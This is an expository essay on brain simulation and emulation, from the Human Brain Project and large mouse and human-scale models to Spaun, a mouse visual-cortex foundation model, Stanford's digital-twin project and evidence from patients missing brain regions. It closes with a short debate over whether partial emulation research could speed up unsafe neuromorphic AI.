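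In 2009, Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. He led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013. Many neuroscientists were unconvinced. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that one of them called the plan "crap" at an earlier meeting in Bern. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* argues for the project but acknowledges the objection that nobody could reproduce the connections among the brain's 100 trillion synapses. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year.

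When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after ten years and about €600 million, it had not simulated a human brain. It left behind EBRAINS, a set of shared research services. A booklet from the project lists tools for analysing medical data, personalised network models, virtual bodies for brain models and access to supercomputers. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* names NEST, a program for simulating large networks of point neurons, as the core spiking simulator. Futurism says the project "fell largely flat", which is fair by the standard of Markram's original goal, but the project did better as a provider of software.

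### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle built a much larger model than Blue Brain's, with a similar kind of detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that this was fast for such a detailed model.

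The neurons were still simplified. They were "perisomatic" models, according to the website of Neulite, the program that simulated them. Such models have active ion channels only around the cell body, and their branches conduct signals passively. Real branches also have active channels, which can amplify a signal on its way to the cell body.

The modellers based the wiring on the Allen Institute's atlas of connections between brain regions. The atlas shows which regions send axons to which others, but not which cells connect, so the modellers had to fill in the individual synapses. Arkhipov said that the model also lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He described the run as a demonstration of technical feasibility and warned that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

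### As many neurons as a human brain

Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the Fugaku project, had already simulated a human-sized cerebellum on an older supercomputer, the K computer. The model had 68 billion neurons, about four-fifths of the number in a whole human brain. His team tested it on a single reflex, which makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range that experimenters have recorded in animals.

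Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, using 14,012 GPUs, the chips that also train most AI systems. Schons reports that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers' own brains. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so each cube would hold about 2 million neurons on average. The scan gave the density of neurons in each cube and the probability of connections between cubes, but it didn't show individual connections, so the program had to generate them. Each simulated neuron had about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

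The Fudan team adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of people judging pictures, as measured by fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The simulated and real signals then had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of people's picture ratings had a correlation of about 0.66 with the actual ratings.

This behavioural result is weak evidence that the model judged the pictures as a person does. The team had fitted it to scans of people performing the same kind of task, so the scans may already have contained much of the answer. An fMRI signal also averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same average.

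In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran networks of up to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, the largest on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger networks, they had four processors build their share of the connections and measured how much memory this took, without running the network. They projected that JUPITER, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Futurism went further, reporting that researchers at Jülich in Germany had shown that a network with as many neurons as the human cortex could run on JUPITER.

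Each point neuron in that network received 11,250 connections from neurons chosen at random, so the network did not represent any particular part of a brain. Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, representing each area by a patch of one square millimetre. It reproduced the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, so it was not processing visual input.

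Feng, Lyu and colleagues' *CerebroSim* (September 2026) reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. The simulation's wiring also came from MRI scans, and it ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. To save memory, the program regenerated synapses as needed, as Izhikevich's had.

Regenerating synapses from a fixed rule makes learning harder to include, because the rule gives each synapse the same strength every time. The program has to store any change that experience makes to that strength, so if most synapses change, it has to store most of them.

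The table compares six of these simulations. Apart from the mouse cortex, they all use point neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | 4.3 million | General anatomical rules | None |
| IBM "cat-scale" model, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 643 for each spike per second | Anatomical statistics | None |
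| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | Anatomical statistics | One eye reflex |
| Fudan human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | Brain scans | Picture ratings, after fitting to scans |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | About 15 | Anatomical data and estimates | None |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 | Atlas of regions and database of cell types | None |

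### Why these models don't think

None of these models copied a brain's wiring neuron by neuron. A scan that gives the probability of connections between two regions can help a programmer invent realistic wiring, but it doesn't show which neurons are connected. Similarly, if telephone records showed that 5% of calls from Leeds went to York, a programmer could use that figure to invent a realistic day's calls, but not to find out whom a particular person rang.

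The missing information can matter a lot. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in the fly model, its response to sugar almost always failed. The human-sized models have neither the right connections between individual neurons nor the right strengths.

Those strengths hold much of what a person has learned, and an MRI scan cannot show them. Schons expects even the first real human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains.

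A human-sized model might instead learn as a child does, but it would need a body and realistic rules for changing its synapses. It would also need a better start than random connections, because genes and activity before birth have already organised a newborn's brain. At the Fudan model's fastest speed, simulating an 18-year childhood would take 1,170 years, and the actual run covered about five minutes of brain activity.

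Even an intelligent model would fail every test of intelligence without a body or some other way to take in questions and give answers. Such a model could in principle have abilities that nobody has noticed, but there is no reason to suspect this of a network with invented wiring and no learned knowledge.

### Memory and messages

The main hardware limits are now memory and the connections between processors, not arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with point neurons in real time would take about 10^14 operations a second, which a single advanced GPU can perform. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and such a GPU has 0.288 terabytes. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs and that they would spend most of their time moving data.

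Spikes are awkward for supercomputers to send because each one carries very little information but may have to reach thousands of neurons on many processors, with a different delay for each connection. Feng and colleagues found that the average message in their simulation was 357 bytes, but the links between processors work best with messages of several thousand bytes. They bundled spikes that were going the same way and used the delays to send some early. Even so, the simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, only about 1% of what its nodes could theoretically perform.

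### The missing human data

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the resolution of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the whole. It came from the temporal cortex of a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the first release included only 104 neurons that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours each. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years, so AI would have to do nearly all of it.

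The images would also be enormous. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and two bytes for each point in the image:

1 mm³ = 10^5 × 10^5 × 10^5 = 10^15 points, or 2 × 10^15 bytes

Electron microscope images take up two petabytes for each cubic millimetre of brain. A human brain has a volume of 1 million to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so images of all of it would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. One compression method can shrink such images by up to 128 times and still allow neurons to be traced, which could reduce the total to about 16 to 22 million terabytes. Imaging the whole brain within a decade would still require about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

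A running point-neuron model of a human brain would need one to three petabytes of storage, about a millionth of what the uncompressed images would take up. Engineers can already build a computer that could hold such a model, but nobody has the images needed to work out what to put in it.

Even perfect images of a brain would not show how its neurons behave, and recordings from living people capture very little of that behaviour. During brain surgery, a single modern probe can record about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Modellers would therefore have to infer most of the behaviour from the brain's structure, which nobody has yet shown to work in a mammal.

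Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then mapped the same tissue and found 523 million synapses. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2% to 3% of a mouse's brain.

### What faster computers would change

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a human-sized model made of point neurons. LineShine has run one with 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the estimates for a human brain. Researchers could still tell whether a model was intelligent if it ran somewhat slower than real time.

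Computing power remains a serious obstacle if neurons must be modeled in more detail. The human brain has more than 9,000 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex model, which ran 32 times slower than real time on most of Fugaku. If the computing required rose in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain at that level of detail in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus. Better software could reduce that number considerably, since each of Fugaku's nodes handled only about 60 neurons. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could already fit on the machine.

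Faster computers alone would not make the present models intelligent, because they would run the same invented wiring more quickly. The models' lack of intelligence is also not evidence against Chalmers's argument that an accurate emulation would be AI, because models with invented wiring are not accurate emulations.

A model of a mouse brain with measured wiring would be a much better test, even with less than a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. If it had a virtual body and realistic plasticity but still could not learn its way through a maze, that would suggest the model was missing something important about neurons.

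## Models of part of a brain: can they be partial AI?

Every brain model built so far is incomplete, yet some of them work. Shiu's fly model, for example, can predict which neurons lift the proboscis, although its synapses never change. Evidence from models and from people with missing brain tissue suggests that the effect of missing parts depends much more on which parts are missing than on how many. A half-finished human emulation may therefore not be half-way to general AI.

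### Three kinds of gap

A partial model of a brain leaves out some regions, processes such as learning, or fine detail. The effects of a missing region vary widely. A small injury to the part of the brainstem that maintains wakefulness can put a person in a coma. But people born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, can learn to walk and talk.

A brain model that lacked a process such as learning might do well at first and then fall behind. After an operation left the patient H.M. unable to form new memories of events, his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before. He could reason and converse, but he could not live independently because he forgot what happened each day. A model whose synapses never changed would be worse off, since H.M. could still learn new movements. It might fail within seconds if it also lacked the brief changes in synaptic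 strength that may help people keep a thought in mind.

Large language models can do a lot without lasting changes to their connections. Developers usually freeze a model's connections before releasing it, and the model keeps track of a long task by rereading the text so far. A copy of a person with frozen connections could also reread its own notes, but it would have to make sense of them with a human working memory, which holds only a few items.

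A model with coarse detail can still work if its errors don't disturb the patterns that matter. The fly model still worked when all its connection strengths were changed by 30%, but not when they were randomly shuffled. Nobody knows which simplifications would still allow a model of human thought to work.

### Spaun: eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons

The best-known model that combines several mental abilities is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published in *Science* in 2012. It has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. Its input is images of 28 by 28 pixels, received through an eye that doesn't move, and it draws its answers with a simulated arm.

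Spaun can do eight tasks without anyone changing the model between them. It identifies the next task from a letter and a number shown to its eye. It copies the style of a handwritten digit, recognises digits, learns which of three options gives the most reward, repeats a list, counts on from a number, and answers questions about which digit was where in a list. The other two tasks involve finding a rule. For example, after seeing 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55, Spaun should write 555.

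The groups of neurons correspond to brain areas. The visual areas compress an image into a much shorter list of numbers, which Eliasmith calls a semantic pointer, and the firing of a population of neurons represents that list. Areas modelled on the prefrontal cortex store the pointers. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, controls where they go next.

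To remember the list "4, 7", Spaun has to record the order as well as the digits. It does this with an operation called circular convolution, written ⊛, which combines two lists of n numbers, a and b, into a third list of the same length:

(a ⊛ b)ⱼ = Σₖ aₖ b₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎, where the positions wrap around after n

memory = FIRST ⊛ FOUR + SECOND ⊛ SEVEN

To find the second digit, Spaun combines the memory with an approximate inverse of SECOND. The result is roughly SEVEN plus noise from the other item, and another group of neurons picks the digit that the result most resembles. Each extra item adds noise, so recall gradually worsens as lists lengthen. Like people, Spaun remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

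Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. On simple rule-finding problems it scored 88%, and people scored 89% on similar ones, after an adjustment because the people chose from a set of answers while Spaun had to produce its own. It took about 0.4 seconds to count up by one, within the range for people counting silently.

These results are impressive for a network of spiking neurons, but Spaun is not a partial copy of anyone's brain. It can count because Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons should calculate, then used a mathematical method to find connection strengths that would produce those calculations. The anatomy guided the overall plan, but nobody measured the individual connections.

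The design also lets researchers predict the effects of damage. Each number depends on many neurons, so losing half of a population would roughly double the squared error from noise and make the answers somewhat worse. Losing the model basal ganglia would stop all eight tasks, because nothing would send information to the right place.

The original Spaun could adjust its choices among three options, but it could not learn a new task. Xuan Choo, one of its creators, described a successor, Spaun 2.0, in a 2018 doctoral thesis. It has about 6.6 million neurons, performs 12 tasks, and can follow general instructions. One extension lets it process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and another lets its arm adapt to unfamiliar forces. Spaun 2.0 can therefore do things its designers did not program one by one, but its range is still tiny compared with a person's or a current language model's.

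### A model of what a mouse's visual cortex does

Whereas Spaun's designers started from tasks, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) started from recordings of neural activity. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, they trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to video. A foundation model is a large network that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses.

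They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, which watched videos with their heads held still while free to run on a treadmill. The shared core of the model learned from only part of this, more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The whole model has four parts:

1. The perspective module uses the position of the eye to work out what the mouse sees.
2. The modulation module takes account of running and pupil size, which are signs of how alert the mouse is.
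3. The core turns the video and these signals into a large set of visual features that change over time.
4. The readout predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one place in the image, using 512 weights that are specific to that neuron.

To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues left the core unchanged and trained only the other parts. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. A neuron responds a little differently each time it gets the same input, so they divided this correlation by an estimate of what a perfect model could reach. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the model passed 0.65 on unfamiliar videos. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.7 would mean the model accounts for about half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's activity.

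The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots, flashing spots and drifting stripes. Many visual neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences in the model, the preferred angle typically differed from the one measured in the mouse by only 4 degrees.

Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by only 2.8%. This suggests that performance declines gradually as parts are removed, but the test measured only how well the model predicts neural activity in a mouse watching a screen. Being unable to account for its own eye movements would presumably impair a mouse more in a task such as catching a cricket.

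### Testing it against the wiring

Wang and colleagues also applied the model to the mouse in which other researchers had recorded and mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which describes this data set, reports that the map contains more than 200,000 cells. For this mouse, the model's accuracy on new videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions.

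The model wasn't trained on the map, so the map offered an independent test. A simple classifier used a neuron's 512 readout weights to identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in, and was right 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It picked the right one of 11 cell types 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Cell types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier deeper in the brain, so the classifier might have been detecting differences in noise. But the weights still improved the predictions when Wang and colleagues took depth into account.

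The weights also helped predict which neurons connect. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to be connected, even when they are in different layers or areas. This is only a tendency, so it isn't enough to reconstruct the circuit.

A model could predict the neurons' activity well and still work quite differently inside. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested this by studying the model's artificial units as a physiologist studies neurons, showing it drifting stripes and moving patterns and comparing the responses at each stage with those from real mice. The stage with feedback loops was fairly similar to the mouse's visual cortex. The early stages were much less like a retina, and included units that responded strongly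 to everything, which a real retina does not have. The last stage matched the recordings by combining many specialised features in a way that Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible. They call the model only a "partial digital twin".

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Wang's model is therefore a simulation of part of a brain. It can replace some experiments on mice, as its creators intended, but it doesn't do what the visual cortex does for a mouse, because it isn't connected to anything that could use the activity it predicts to recognise an owl or run away.

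### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

In November 2026, Stanford University announced that it would try something similar with people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount.

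Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) outlines ten rounds of experiments, each covering a new set of abilities. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The team will use two kinds of scanner on each participant, one after the other, to measure both the location and the timing of brain activity precisely. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to about a millimetre but follows it slowly, because it tracks blood flow. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond timing but locates them much less precisely.

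The project's main purpose is medical. The researchers hope eventually to predict where to stimulate a brain to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, they could not recruit anyone because they were waiting for approval from the university's ethics board.

The most ambitious part of the plan is the institute's "super-resolution hypothesis". The researchers propose that a single model that has to match the MRI scans, the magnetic recordings and people's behaviour may reveal brain activity in finer detail than any one of those sources. They hope it could rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

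Combining the data should rule out many possible patterns of activity, but the two scanners together still couldn't distinguish between countless others. The Stanford model could therefore fill in plausible detail that is wrong. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face can make the same kind of mistake, adding typical eyelashes that may not match the person's own. The institute plans to test the model on data withheld from training. Comparing its output with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains would be a stronger test of the fine detail.

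Other researchers doubt how useful such models will be. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a published exchange between Patrick Mineault and Bing Brunton about whether models that predict brain activity also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Both have examined what virtual flies do and don't prove. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, also caution that accurate prediction is not enough by itself.

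The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together*, an essay by a former leader of data work at the Human Brain Project, also argues that brain models often fail on data from a new laboratory because they cannot separate differences between brains from differences in method. One common electrical error shifts a neuron's measured voltage by 10 to 15 millivolts, and laboratories don't agree on whether to correct it. The model neuron in the first section fired only 20 millivolts above rest. Stanford can avoid some of these problems by collecting all its data with the same equipment and procedures. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026 to predict MRI responses to sights, sounds and language, was trained on data from more people (about 720) but far fewer hours (just over 1,000).

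A pooled model would not be a copy of any participant. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick says in the university's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* that a true digital twin represents one individual and keeps receiving data from that person's brain. With 140 hours per person, the Stanford team might be able to adapt a shared model to each participant, as Wang's team did for each mouse.

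If the finished Stanford model could also predict what people say about a scene, it would be able to describe scenes itself, since predicting a description means producing one. Ordinary AI systems already describe scenes well without brain data. The Stanford model would be interesting because its errors and reaction times resembled a person's.

### Living with half a cortex or no cerebellum

The best evidence about how much of the brain general intelligence needs comes from people who lack large parts of it. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Margaret Pulsifer and her colleagues followed 71 such children at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Of the 53 who had IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. Many scored low both times because the disease that caused their seizures had already done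 harm, but losing the hemisphere usually made little further difference.

A few patients do remarkably well. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man who had lost his left hemisphere, which usually handles language, at the age of five. Twenty-one years later his language and intelligence were above normal. Such cases get published because they are unusual. In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues found a more typical result. Young people with one hemisphere averaged above 80% on tests of recognising faces and words, whichever hemisphere they had, but did clearly worse than people with two.

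The cerebellum is a more extreme case by neuron count. In 2015, doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who was born without one. She did not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven, and she was still unsteady and slurred her speech slightly. Her intellectual impairment was mild, and she was married with a daughter.

These cases show that a neuron count is a poor measure of general intelligence. A model without half the cortex would just pass Zanichelli and colleagues' original 90% rule. A model of the Chinese woman's brain would fail it badly, even though she had far more general intelligence than any brain model built so far.

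An engineer who deleted half the cortex from a scan of an adult would probably not get a capable emulation. The children's remaining hemispheres had years to take over the lost functions, and often began before the operation, while the other side was failing. Adults recover much less. A 47-year-old man who lost his left hemisphere to a tumour in the 1960s could at first say little apart from swear words and a few short phrases, though his understanding of speech later improved. A scan of an ordinary adult with the left hemisphere deleted would start in a similar condition, and would never improve if the model also lacked plasticity.

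Missing tissue can also be less harmful than faulty tissue. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described a boy called Alex who had hardly spoken by the age of eight and a half, when surgeons removed his diseased left hemisphere. He began to talk some months later, after his doctors had withdrawn his epilepsy drugs, and by his mid-teens he spoke about as well as a child of eight to ten. The diseased hemisphere, the drugs or both had apparently been impeding his speech. Similarly, a badly modelled region that sends wrong signals to the rest of an emulation might do more harm than a missing one.

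The people in these studies still had working neurons, chemistry and plasticity in their remaining brain tissue. The studies are therefore evidence that a mind can do without certain regions, but not that it can do without learning or run on crudely modelled neurons.

### AI built from pieces of a brain

Researchers might learn enough from part of a brain to build an intelligent machine long before they could copy a whole one. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares three routes to general AI: writing it from scratch, emulating a particular person, and borrowing key features of the brain's design. Eth calls the last of these "neuromorphic" AI, using the word more broadly than when it describes brain-like chips. This approach requires a better understanding of the brain's principles than emulation does, but much less detail.

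Eth reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, considers this borrowed design the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than a program written from scratch, so its builders would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an emulated person would have. Bostrom therefore suggests that it might be better not to promote emulation, even if it is safer than AI written from scratch, because work on emulation could produce the borrowed design first.

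A critic of emulation research extended this argument in 2026:

1. To emulate a person, researchers must get many different things right, including the slow changes in neurons that let people learn and form new ideas.
2. They will succeed with the easier parts first, and the hardest may take decades.
3. Some of the early parts could make a machine more capable without making it human.
4. AI companies have the staff and money to exploit those parts, and a large research project could not keep them secret.
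5. The features that make people care about one another might be among the last to arrive, and companies have less reason to look for them.
6. Emulation research therefore does harm until it is nearly complete, and it will probably stall before then.

The critic accepts that a finished emulation would be very valuable and might help people control other AI, but objects to the stages between about 5% and 95% completion.

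The third step is the most doubtful. The critic concedes that AI seems to have gained little from neuroscience so far. The usual counterexample is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design that grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. They studied a small number of neurons, decades before anyone tried to emulate a brain, so ordinary neuroscience might produce the useful principle whether or not anyone pursues emulation. Detailed wiring diagrams may be among the safer kinds of research, as the critic partly accepts, because they show how parts connect without explaining what the connections are for.

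AI has also advanced so far without copying the brain that a partial emulation may have little to add. The danger is greatest if the brain still does something important that AI does badly, and learning from limited experience is a good candidate. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words while growing up, whereas developers train language models on many trillions. If modellers discovered how the cortex learns from so little data, AI companies would have a strong reason to use the same method.

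Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They consider humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without too much risk and understand what others mean. These are also abilities, though, so a system that copes better with surprises is safer if it has good goals and more dangerous if it doesn't.

Eth has a different answer to Bostrom. He argues that tiny probes able to record inside living neurons would help emulation more than the borrowed design, because only emulation depends on so much detail. He may be right that emulation would gain more, but he also says the probes would greatly benefit neuroscience in general, which the borrowed design needs, so they could speed up both.

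The critic's objection is stronger when it concerns machine learning. Researchers who cannot measure part of a brain may train an artificial network to fill the gap. The resulting model may act like a person for half a minute, then drift away from human behaviour as it learns by rules unlike a human's. Bertram's findings give this worry some support, since Wang's model predicted the activity of a mouse's neurons well but processed images differently from the mouse's brain. A model trained in the same way to imitate a kind person might match their answers without sharing whatever makes them kind.

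### Part of an intelligence, part of a mind

In the ability sense, Spaun is a partial AI only in the way any narrow AI is. It recognises digits and finds simple rules, but ordinary programs do both better. Its simulated neurons make it more interesting to psychologists without making it more capable.

An unfinished emulation of a human brain might be a different sort of partial AI, with broad abilities and one serious gap. H.M. could talk about almost anything, solve puzzles and understand jokes, but he lacked one ability, and its absence affected everything he did. An accurate model of an adult human brain without a hippocampus, given suitable senses and a way to reply, might have a similar profile. On Hendrycks's test, it would score zero for storing new memories and respectably elsewhere, so "narrow" would be a poor description of it. No existing brain model comes close, because none has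 an adult human's measured wiring.

Whether an incomplete model could have part of a mind is a harder question, and the answer may differ for understanding and feeling. People can understand something partially, as Searle did German. Spaun recognises a 3, knows that 4 comes next and can write it down. A functionalist might say that it has a small part of a person's understanding of "three", even though it has never counted objects. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a belief makes sense only as part of a large network of other beliefs. On that view, Spaun's few skills with digits may not amount to any understanding. Searle would deny that Spaun understands anything, but for a different reason. He held that running a program is not enough for understanding, however many neurons the program simulates.

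Consciousness can be partial in at least one sense. Damage to a particular area of the visual cortex can leave a person seeing only in shades of grey, with no loss of wakefulness or thought. If a complete emulation would be conscious, a version without that area might have the same gap in its experience. People with one hemisphere also seem fully conscious, though they lack some abilities.

It is less clear whether there is anything between having some experience and having none. Schwitzgebel has argued that there are borderline cases, in which neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" is quite right. Many people find such cases impossible to imagine. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that even familiar states such as drowsiness and light anaesthesia cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more conscious. If they are right, no percentage of completeness could measure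 how much of a mind a model has.

Surgeons create something close to a biological partial model when they disconnect a diseased hemisphere instead of removing it. The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply but is cut off from the senses, the muscles and the rest of the brain. In 2025, Michele Colombo, Marcello Massimini and colleagues reported recordings from ten children who had undergone this operation. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and these persisted for months or years. Slow waves usually accompany unconsciousness, so the isolated hemisphere probably felt little or nothing, although it could not have reported any experience. An accurate model of a detached piece of cortex should produce the same waves. To produce waking activity, a modeller would probably have to supply the signals that normally arrive from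 the brainstem and surrounding parts of the brain.
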